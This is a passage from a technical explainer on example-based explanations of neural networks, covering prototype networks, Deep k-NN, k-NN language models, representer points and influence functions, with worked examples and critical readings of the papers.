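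Here $z$ runs over the 49 vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when some part of the photograph is very close to the prototype. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.95 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

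The last layer computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a woodpecker's head and the wing 4.4 against a woodpecker's wing, and both counted towards the right answer. The user sees each region next to the piece of a training image that it matched.

Training goes through three stages, which Chen and colleagues say can be repeated:

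1. The program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Apart from the classification error, it minimises a cluster cost, which draws some part of each training image towards a prototype of its own species, and a separation cost, which drives all its parts away from the prototypes of other species.
2. The program replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same species. From then on, the prototype *is* the network's representation of a real piece of a photograph.
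3. The program adjusts the weights of the last layer. It pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "it must be this species because it isn't that one".

The third stage addresses the elimination that was so prominent in the digit network. The second removes the need for a decoder, but changing the prototypes could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species is far enough ahead. For $m'$ prototypes per species, the required lead is

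$$2m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. The product in the brackets is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per species the lead has to be more than 13.8 points. Since even a very good match adds only about 6 points, the theorem protects confident predictions but says little about close ones.

ProtoPNet's accuracy depended on the convolutional network it was built on, ranging from 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes to 2.9 points above it. The best single version reached 80.2% on photographs cropped to the bird. Adding the scores of three versions raised this to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time. Chen and colleagues say the combined model is interpretable in the same way, but a full explanation for one species would involve thirty prototypes instead of ten.

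### What it changes to put the comparison inside the model

A prototype network shows the user the same similarity scores that it used to make its prediction. Chen and colleagues make this their main argument against explanations produced after training. They point out that one could also find the images that most strongly activate a unit in an ordinary network and call them prototypes, but the network would not use them to make its predictions.

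Building the comparison into the model also removes some of the problems with Caruana's distance, such as its dependence on the scale of the hidden units. In the digit network, stretching one of the 40 entries in both the encoded images and the prototypes changes the distances unequally, and the output weights generally cannot undo this. A unit also cannot affect the list of matches without affecting the output, because the output depends on the distances.

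A ProtoPNet prototype doesn't show whether the training photograph it came from caused the prediction. If someone deleted that photograph and retrained the network, a similar piece of another photograph would probably become the prototype.

The region marked on the photograph is also less exact than it looks. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of values. But in a deep convolutional network, the vector at one grid position usually depends on a much larger area of the photograph, so even when the rectangle surrounds the head, the score may also depend on other parts of the image.

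A score of 6.5 means that two vectors are close. The user takes it to mean that two heads look alike, which is true only if the network's measure of similarity matches the user's.

### When close vectors do not look alike

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if the network scores two pieces of an image as similar exactly when a human finds them similar. They tested this agreement in both directions, training ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs with three different convolutional networks.

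The first experiment started with a photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head. A program then changed the pixels by no more than 8 on a scale of 255, to raise the prototype's similarity to some other part of the bird and lower its similarity to the head. After 40 rounds, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a high similarity score. The photograph looked the same to a person and the network still predicted the right species, but its explanation had become absurd.

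This shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but the changes were designed to cause the failure. Such changes can fool neural networks in general, as is well known, but they are unlikely to occur by chance, so users need to worry about them mainly if someone has a reason to tamper with the explanation.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as low-quality JPEG files. This could happen without an attacker if photographs came from different sources. They then took compressed test photographs of these species that the network classified correctly, and gave it the uncompressed originals. The similarity scores dropped sharply, even though the two versions looked almost identical to a person. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the network had used traces of the compression to recognise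 the species.

Learning to use the compression traces is sensible, because they rule out half of the species in this dataset. But the display shows two similar wings side by side, so the viewer naturally concludes that the wing's markings mattered. The similarity score is faithful in that the network used it, but the picture doesn't show that compression contributed to the score. A radiologist might similarly overlook the writing on two matching mammograms.

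The scale of the problem is harder to judge, because Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate both effects with selected examples and trained only one network of each type per experiment. They describe their paper as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They consider the risk greater in medical imaging than in images of birds, because most people can see that a stomach is not a head, but a mistaken match between two patches of tissue is much less obvious.

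Training the network on deliberately altered images, or on a wider variety of images, made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy. This weakens the argument that built-in explanations barely reduce accuracy, since the accuracy figures for ProtoPNet come from networks trained without either method.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of models that compare parts of the input with prototypes, lists three reasons why researchers regard ProtoPNet as interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues count against only the third reason, because a piece of a compressed photograph can represent its species very well in the training data due to features that people cannot see.

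Another approach is to explain the prototypes themselves. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which appeared before the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, applies a further explanation method to ProtoPNet's prototypes after training. Such a method could show the viewer what a match depends on, but it would reintroduce post-hoc explanation into a model designed to avoid it.

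## Neighbours from every layer, and neighbours that vote

A prototype network needs its own kind of training, but Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Deep k-NN), proposed by Papernot and McDaniel in 2018, starts from an ordinary trained network and changes only how it makes predictions. It searches for similar training examples at every layer, whereas Caruana's network had only one hidden layer to search. The labels of the neighbours it finds determine its prediction.

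Papernot and McDaniel hoped to use the neighbours both to explain predictions and to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs include adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

### How Deep k-NN reaches an answer

As in Caruana's method, the program first stores the training examples' activation vectors, but it does so for every layer. It then handles a query in five steps:

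1. Run the query through the network and record its activation vector at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the $k$ training examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's.
3. Collect the labels of these neighbours.
4. For each possible answer, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
5. Compare these counts with the counts for other examples whose labels are known.

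The second step would be slow without a shortcut, because the first layers of an image network can output tens of thousands of numbers per image. Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same group. A simple version draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector is on. Two vectors with a small angle between them are usually on the same side. The program compares the query only with the training examples in its group, so it may occasionally miss a true neighbour in another group.

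The count in the fourth step is the *nonconformity* of label $j$ for input $x$:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \big|\{\,i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\,\}\big|,$$

where $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. A low count means that the training data support the label.

To judge whether a count is low, the program compares it with counts from a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples held out of training. For each calibration example, it computes the same count, called the nonconformity, using the example's true label. The score $p_j(x)$ is the fraction of calibration examples whose count is at least as high as $\alpha(x,j)$. This comparison comes from conformal prediction, a general method for measuring how reliable a prediction is.

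The label with the highest $p_j$ becomes the prediction, and its $p_j$ is the prediction's *credibility*. The *confidence* is 1 minus the second-highest $p_j$.

Suppose that $k = 5$ and that a network with three layers receives a handwritten digit:

| Layer | Labels of the neighbours | Neighbours that are not 9 | Neighbours that are not 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 4, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 4 |
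| Third | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 3 | 12 |

In this illustration, the calibration set has ten examples, with counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Four of these are at least 3, the count for the digit 9, so that digit's score is 0.4. None reaches 12, the count for the digit 4, so its score is 0. The other digits have no neighbours, so each has a count of 15 and a score of 0. Deep k-NN therefore predicts 9, with a credibility of 0.4 and a confidence of 1.

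A confidence of 1 means only that no other digit had any support by this standard. If no digit had appeared more than five times among the fifteen neighbours, every digit would have had a count of at least 10 and a score of 0. The confidence would still have been 1, but the credibility would have been 0. Papernot and McDaniel found that confidence was high for a large majority of inputs, and concentrated on credibility.

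The count ignores how far away the neighbours are. An image unlike any training example still has five nearest neighbours at each layer, and if they were all 9s, its credibility would be 1. Deep k-NN can detect strange inputs only because the neighbours of such inputs usually have mixed labels.

The separate lists also show how the neighbours change from layer to layer, which a search of one layer would miss. In the example, two 4s are among the digit's neighbours in the first layer but are gone by the third. Papernot and McDaniel used such lists to study altered pictures of traffic signs. In the early layers, the neighbours of these pictures had a wider variety of labels than those of ordinary pictures, so the error began well before the network produced its wrong answer.

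### Accuracy, and inputs from elsewhere

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with 75 neighbours per layer on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB).

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Deep k-NN, which predicts from the neighbours' labels, was almost as accurate as the network itself. But the two can make different mistakes. Each was wrong on about 9% of the house numbers, so they could in principle have disagreed on almost one photograph in five. When they disagree, the neighbours explain only Deep k-NN's answer.

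They then gave the trained systems images that did not belong to the task. For comparison, they recorded the network's softmax probability, the probability it assigns to its own answer.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average softmax probability | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 52% | 15% |
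| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility was lower than the softmax probability in every row, as it should be for images unrelated to the training data. But the two percentages are not on the same scale. The softmax probability was nearly always above 80% on ordinary test images, so an average of 33% is also a clear warning. Credibility varied much more on ordinary images and was sometimes low. A better test would set a threshold for each measure that rejects the same share of ordinary images, then count how many unrelated images each measure accepts.

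High credibility also helped to find labelling errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images on which Deep k-NN gave a highly credible answer that contradicted the dataset's label. Several of these images were plainly mislabelled, such as a 4 labelled as a 9.

Deep k-NN had mixed results on adversarial examples. One attack on the digits reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%, and Deep k-NN raised it to 94.4%. Against another attack, Deep k-NN was only 16.8% accurate, although most of its wrong answers had low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel also attacked their own method by making an image's first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class. This succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers, often by changing the image so much that a person would also have read it differently. Other researchers later designed more effective attacks on Deep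 k-NN, so it is not a reliable defence against someone who knows how it works.

### The basketball photograph

With 75 neighbours at each layer, even a four-layer network returns 300 training examples for every query. Nobody will look through them all, so any display has to show only some of them. The best-known display in Papernot and McDaniel's paper shows how much the choice matters.

An earlier study of racial bias had found that a ResNet, a widely used image network, classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel repeated the experiment and displayed the ten nearest training images. Seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones. Many of the players wore white or had their arms in a similar position to Obama's, and the basketball was often in the air near the top of the picture, like the football.

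They then cropped the photograph to remove the football. The network's answer changed to "racket", and the ten nearest images were now all of white tennis players dressed in white, with a hand in the air, on green backgrounds.

Papernot and McDaniel conjecture that the ball was an important factor in the first answer, either instead of skin colour or in addition to it. A few lines later they state without qualification that the ball's position and appearance contributed.

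The conjecture is plausible, but its support comes from the cropping. Removing the ball changed the answer, which is direct evidence that this part of the picture mattered, although the crop also changed the framing. The neighbours add much less, because the program took them only from the class the network had predicted. If the photograph's true nearest neighbours included American footballers or baseball pitchers, the display could not have shown them. The program also used only the last hidden layer. It therefore lacked both distinguishing features of Deep k-NN, which searches every layer and allows neighbours to disagree.

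The seven black players are equally hard to interpret without knowing what share of the "basketball" training images show black players. If it is about 70%, ten random pictures from the class would look much the same, and nearly all of them would contain a ball too. The tennis players are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cropping the photograph doesn't test whether the man's skin colour affected the answer, because the same man appears in both versions.

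### Counting neighbours to find the important words

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied Deep k-NN to text and used the neighbours to find out which words in a sentence mattered, rather than using the neighbours themselves as the explanation.

A common way to measure a word's importance to a prediction is to delete the word and see how far the network's probability for its answer falls. Neural networks often give high probabilities even to meaningless text, so Wallace and colleagues measured *conformity* instead, the percentage of neighbours over all layers that share the predicted label. One of their networks had five layers to search, with 75 neighbours from each, or 375 in total. If the network predicts that a film review is positive and 360 of its neighbours are positive, its conformity is 96%. If deleting "charismatic" reduces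 the number of positive neighbours to 270, conformity falls to 72%, and the word's importance is 24 percentage points.

This count uses the network's own predictions for the training texts as labels, whereas Papernot and McDaniel used the labels in the dataset. High conformity therefore means that the network gave similar texts the same answer, which may be wrong for all of them.

Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original networks on six tasks. On film reviews averaging 20 words, the new method highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 for the same procedure with probabilities and 5.3 for a gradient-based method. It also did better on words whose usual meaning is misleading. Wallace and colleagues put "terribly" in front of a word of praise in 66 positive examples, as in "terribly impressive", then ranked the words in each example from most negative to most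 positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with gradients, 1.7 with probabilities and 7.9 with conformity.

The network may have treated "terribly" as a criticism, even though a reader would agree that it isn't one here. If so, the older methods were right to mark it, and the new highlights look more sensible because they leave out a real weakness in the network. They describe Deep k-NN's decision, which is less sensitive to small changes than the network's own output. That decision can also be too insensitive. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting any one of them barely changes the neighbours, and the program may highlight nothing.

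The method was more revealing on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the pairs had habits that reveal the label, such as using "nobody" or "sleeping" to create a contradiction. Whenever "nobody" appeared in a contradiction, conformity ranked it as the most important word, which suggests that the network had learned to use the word as a shortcut.

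### Reading the neighbours of mistakes

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, looked for such shortcuts in the neighbours. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on natural language inference and represented each sentence pair by one vector from the last layer, which had worked better than the alternatives they tried. Before measuring Euclidean distances, they rescaled every entry of the vectors to have the same spread over the training data. This removes the dependence on scale that was a problem in Caruana's method.

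In one pair, a man in a white and orange shirt jumps into the air, and the second sentence says that his feet are not touching the ground. BERT wrongly called this a contradiction. Its four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned someone in purple clothing, which suggested that BERT had come to associate colours with contradiction. Rajani and colleagues tested this hypothesis with LIME, which also gave the colour words a high weight.

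Rajani and colleagues then trained BERT on an enlarged set that included versions of the same pairs, which people had changed slightly to reverse the answer. BERT now classified the jumping man example correctly, which they count as a success. But all four new neighbours were entailments with "not" or "isn't" in the second sentence, like the query, so BERT may have replaced one superficial match with another.

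On a different pair, the larger training set introduced an error. BERT had correctly predicted "neutral" for a sentence about two men, one of whom was not dressed up for a night out. After the new training it predicted "contradiction". The four nearest neighbours all contained "not". Three were contradictions, and the fourth was probably mislabelled. Rajani and colleagues found that accuracy on entailments with a negation had dropped by 10%.

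The neighbours could also correct the model. When BERT's probability for its answer was below a threshold, the program replaced the answer with a weighted vote among the neighbours, in which closer ones counted for more. The gains were small. On a set of deliberately difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa. In the other six comparisons, it rose by half a percentage point at most.

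With this arrangement, the neighbours' role changes from one query to the next. On the original SNLI pairs, the threshold for BERT was 0.74. If BERT gives its answer a probability of 0.75, the neighbours are a post-hoc explanation, but at 0.73 they determine the prediction. A user would have to know which case applied.

Disagreement between a model and its neighbours can also point to errors in the data. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set of 1,666 pairs, then flagged examples where BERT's prediction differed from the nearest neighbour's label. They found 73% of the wrong labels, and 84% of the examples they flagged were mislabelled. They also removed the most frequently retrieved examples and retrained the model, which tests more directly whether the neighbours account for its predictions.

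### Ten votes from one layer

Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, simplified the idea enough for a person to take in. Their method, EBE-DNN, searches one layer, finds perhaps ten neighbours by cosine similarity and returns their most common label. Each of the $k$ neighbours has a weight of $1/k$, so if seven of ten are automobiles, "automobile" scores 0.7. The final step uses only the ten pictures and their labels.

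Voting still requires choosing a layer. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet18, a network with 20 convolutional layers, on MNIST, on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, and tested the vote at every layer. On the digits and the clothing, the vote was most accurate at the middle layers, where it was often more accurate than the network itself. On CIFAR-10, it was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The number of neighbours mattered far less than the choice of layer.

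The retrieved images also changed from layer to layer. For a blue car on a white background, the first layers returned other blue and white images, regardless of what they showed. The middle layers returned cars with similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. The deepest layers returned vehicles in general, some of which did not look much like the query. A user who saw the neighbours from only one layer could conclude that the network had relied on colour, shape or category, depending on the layer. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* likewise measures agreement with the network separately for each layer.

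How good the neighbours look can influence the choice of layer. Dong and colleagues use layer 14 for their main illustrations, although they single out layers 16 and 19 as matching the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. They infer from the ten neighbours of a cat picture that the triangular ears were important to the network, but almost any ten pictures of cats would show triangular ears. It would be better to compare the neighbours with ten random cat pictures and look for features that only the neighbours share with the query.

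A vote at layer 14 doesn't use the six convolutional layers that follow, so it faithfully explains EBE-DNN's answer but doesn't show what those layers contribute to ResNet18's. Dong and colleagues present the examples as an insight into how ResNet18 classifies images, which would require at least that EBE-DNN and ResNet18 give the same answer for the image.

### Neighbours in a language model's next word

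*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) uses neighbours to predict text, adding to the network's answer instead of replacing it. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Khandelwal and colleagues start from the idea that recognising that two contexts are alike is easier than knowing what follows them. A reader who knows none of Dickens's books can still see that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have similar continuations.

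Their k-NN language model first runs the trained network over a collection of text. For every position, it stores the activation vector of the preceding context, together with the word that actually came next. To continue a new text $x$, it finds the $k$ stored contexts closest to it. If neighbour $i$ lies at squared Euclidean distance $d_i$ and $v_i$ is the word that followed it, then the neighbours give word $y$ the probability

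$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i}}.$$

The model mixes this with the network's own probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

For example, "Dickens is the author of" might have three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3. The first and third continue with "Oliver" and the second with "Bleak". Their shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the neighbours give "Oliver" a probability of 0.755. If the network alone gives it 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the final probability is $0.25 \times 0.755 + 0.75 \times 0.10 \approx 0.26$. The nearest neighbour contributes about 0.17 of that 0.26.

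Few other methods can measure so exactly how much one stored example added to a prediction. But the neighbours do not explain the 0.075 of the probability that came from the network's weights. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, they can contribute at most 25 percentage points. In practice the model also used 1,024 neighbours per word, so a single passage may account for very little. *TokenShapley* (2025) builds on the same store of contexts to trace individual words of generated text back to their sources.

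Khandelwal and colleagues mainly wanted better predictions. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the neighbours reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without any further training. Adding a second memory for the document in progress reduced it to 15.79, a record at the time.

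The choice of vector mattered here too. On the validation data, perplexity was 17.96 without neighbours, 17.07 when the search compared the network's final output vectors, and 16.06 when it compared vectors from slightly earlier in the last layer. Khandelwal and colleagues suspect that the last part of that layer is used mainly for the prediction, while the earlier part represents the context.

The stored text can include passages the network was never trained on. In another experiment, a network trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia searched a store of 3 billion words and reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion. Most of the passages it retrieved therefore changed its predictions directly, without ever having influenced its weights.

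### What retrieved passages help with

Khandelwal and colleagues thought the method was especially helpful for rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found the opposite for rare words. They re-split the Wikipedia text to put more rare words in the test portion. Perplexity still improved overall, from 17.30 to 15.68, but the neighbours gave words with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences in the stored text a lower probability than the network alone did. The correct rare word was usually not among the retrieved continuations. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still credits the method with substantially better prediction of rare words.

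Finding the right passage does not guarantee the right answer either. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested the method with three newer language models. It helped with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but generally hurt on questions that require several steps. One question was which star of *Stargate SG-1* had also appeared in *Twin Peaks*. The search returned only actors from *Stargate SG-1*, because each passage matched just part of the question.

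Geng and colleagues then made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbours. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, Llama 3's score rose from 25.1% to 49.9%, so the model still failed about half the time. A user who saw the relevant passage beside a wrong answer might easily assume the model had used it properly.

Helpful neighbours may also look irrelevant. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and tested whether the models assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. Retrieval raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on relative clauses from 41% to 70% for rare words and from 89% to 95% for common words. This does not contradict Nishida and colleagues, since a model can assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one without giving a high probability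 to any particular rare word.

The gain came mostly from retrieved sentences with the same grammatical structure. Searching by meaning alone was mostly no better than not searching. The sentence that helped can therefore be on a different subject, and a reader who expects neighbours to share a subject would probably dismiss it.

### Successors that drop the examples

Retrieving neighbours takes storage and time. Even for the smallest GPT-2, the store for about 100 million words of Wikipedia takes up nearly 500 gigabytes. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, therefore trained a small network to imitate the probabilities that the neighbours would have given. They computed $p_{\text{kNN}}$ once for every context in the training text, and trained the network both to reproduce it and to predict the actual next word. The network's output then replaces $p_{\text{kNN}}$ in the mixing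 formula.

The small network did better than the neighbour lookup it imitates. With the smallest GPT-2, looking up neighbours lowered perplexity from 24.89 to 15.62, and the small network lowered it to 13.36. In a separate test on medical text with a newer model, predictions took 2.17 times as long as normal with neighbours and 1.28 times as long with the small network. *MLP Memory* (2025) replaces the store in a similar way. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the closeness of contexts to smooth the probabilities of the next word, also without looking up neighbours at prediction time.

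Other work uses the search for different purposes. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) speeds up a translation system that uses the same mixing formula, and *kNNProxy* (2026) uses retrieved contexts to detect machine-written text.

The small network that Cao and colleagues trained to replace the store may raise the probability of "Oliver" just as the three passages about Dickens did. But it doesn't retrieve passages that we could show to explain the prediction, and for explanation those were the most useful part of the store.

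## Do the neighbours account for the prediction?

In a k-NN language model, each retrieved passage adds a known amount to the probability of the next word. An ordinary network retrieves nothing, but *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) showed that its class scores can still be written as a sum with one term for each training example. Each term depends on the example's similarity to the query and on a separate weight, which a list of neighbours leaves out.

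### A class score as a sum over training examples

The result holds for networks whose training includes a penalty on large weights in the last layer, which is common practice. Write $h(x)$ for the activation vector of example $x$ in the last hidden layer, $w_c$ for the output weights of class $c$, and $s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x)$ for that class's score. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \lambda \sum_c \lVert w_c \rVert^2,$$

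where $L_i$ is the error on training example $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Once training has converged, small changes to $w_c$ no longer reduce this total, so its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_c(x_i)}\, h(x_i) + 2\lambda w_c = 0.$$

Solving for $w_c$ gives

$$w_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\, h(x_i), \qquad \alpha_{ic} = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_c(x_i)}.$$

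The output weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' activation vectors. Taking the dot product with the query's vector gives the score:

$$s_c(q) = \sum_i \alpha_{ic}\,\big(h(x_i)\cdot h(q)\big).$$

The dot product measures how similar the example is to the query. With the usual error function for classification, the coefficient $\alpha_{ic}$ is $(y_{ic} - p_{ic})/(2\lambda n)$, where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ for example $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if the example has that label and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient is close to zero for an example that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, and farther from zero for a difficult one.

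Suppose that a digit network has two hidden units, that $1/(2\lambda n)$ is 0.5, and that the query has activations $(2, 1)$. These are three of its training examples:

| Example | Label | Activations | Distance from query | Probability of 9 | Coefficient for 9 | Dot product | Contribution to the score for 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | (2, 1.1) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 0.05 |
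| B | 9 | (1, 2) | 1.41 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| C | 4 | (2, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.98 | −0.49 | 4.9 | −2.40 |

A is much nearer to the query than B but contributes only a sixteenth as much. C is as near as A but lowers the score, because the network treats it like a 9 but its label is 4. A list of neighbours would rank A and C equally and might leave out B.

Neighbours like A are common because, in a well-trained network, most of the examples near an ordinary query are easy, so each has a small coefficient. Together they may contribute a lot to the score, but the three or four that fit in a display account for little of it.

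Yeh and colleagues used the negative terms to investigate an error. Their network for recognising animals misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that lowered the antelope score most. The four photographs had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant" but also showed antelopes. Yeh and colleagues suggest cleaning up such labels. Retraining the network afterwards would have tested their diagnosis.

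For these photographs they used a second version of the method, designed for already-trained networks. It fits a new last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the old network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, the sum reproduced the old network's output almost perfectly, and the procedure took less than a minute.

The coefficients mean something different in this version, because the new layer learns from the old network's probabilities instead of the labels. If the new layer gave C a 97% probability of being a 9, its coefficient would be $0.5 \times (0.98 - 0.97) = 0.005$ instead of −0.49. C would raise the score for 9, and its coefficient would no longer show that it is mislabelled.

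*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that the sum depends only on the last hidden layer. It takes the activation vectors as given, although the training examples shaped them too. The sum exactly breaks down the finished network's score, but it doesn't predict the score the network would have given if trained without A, because retraining would also change the hidden layer and the other coefficients.

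### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate what would happen without an example, and do so without retraining. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the error on $x$, a list of how fast that error changes with each weight in the network. Removing $x$ from the training set changes the error on the query by about

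$$\frac{1}{n}\; g(q)^{\top} H^{-1} g(x).$$

$H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, reflects how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. If the result is positive, removing the example would increase the error, so the example helped.

Koh and Liang compared influence with plain similarity in a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Unlike similarity, influence depends on an example's training error, so outliers with a high error can matter more than typical cases. An example also has more influence if the change it makes to the weights does little to raise the error on other examples. One training image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, which the similarity between the images would not have revealed.

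In another test, Koh and Liang retrained the last layer of a network to separate dogs from fish. The network correctly classified a picture of a clownfish, and some of the training images that helped most were dogs. Training on a dog can raise the "fish" score of images that differ from it in the right ways. A list of nearest neighbours can never include such examples, since they help by being different. However, Koh and Liang plotted influence against distance between raw pixels, so their results are weaker evidence about how well distance in a hidden layer would have tracked influence.

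A prediction's nearest neighbours may not be the training examples that most influenced it. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They deliberately left only four children under ten in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. A nearest-neighbour search over all 127 features could easily have found adults with similar medical histories instead.

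The formula is an approximation that assumes training has found the single best set of weights, which rarely holds for neural networks. Koh and Liang checked it on a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. They removed the 100 most influential examples one at a time, each time continuing training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The estimated and actual changes in error had a correlation of 0.86. This is good evidence that the formula works for a network of this size, but weak evidence that it works for networks with millions of weights or for retraining from scratch.

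Influence is also slow to compute. Yeh and colleagues took 267 seconds on average to calculate it for one CIFAR-10 query, compared with 0.1 seconds for their own sum after about 7 seconds of preparation. For more than 30% of the test images, the influence they calculated was exactly zero for every training example.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) applied the removal test to nearest neighbours in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*. To choose a layer, they first took 1,000 test images per dataset, found each one's nearest training image by cosine similarity at each layer, and checked whether that training image's label matched the network's prediction for the test image.

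On MNIST, agreement between the neighbours and the network's decisions rose from 0.962 in the first layer to 0.998 in the last. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.328 after the first layer to 0.756 after the three main blocks of the network and 0.881 at the end. The last layer was therefore used to find neighbours. But a neighbour can have the predicted label without having affected the prediction.

For the removal test, they took 500 test images from each dataset and found each image's nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images. They removed those neighbours, retrained the network from scratch and checked whether the predicted label had changed. For comparison, they removed the most influential examples according to Koh and Liang's method. The table gives the percentage of test images whose predicted label changed:

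| Number of examples removed | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, most influential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth of the predictions on CIFAR-10 changed when one neighbour was removed from the 50,000 training images. It is hard to believe that the absence of one image caused this, especially since removing 20 neighbours had no more effect than removing one.

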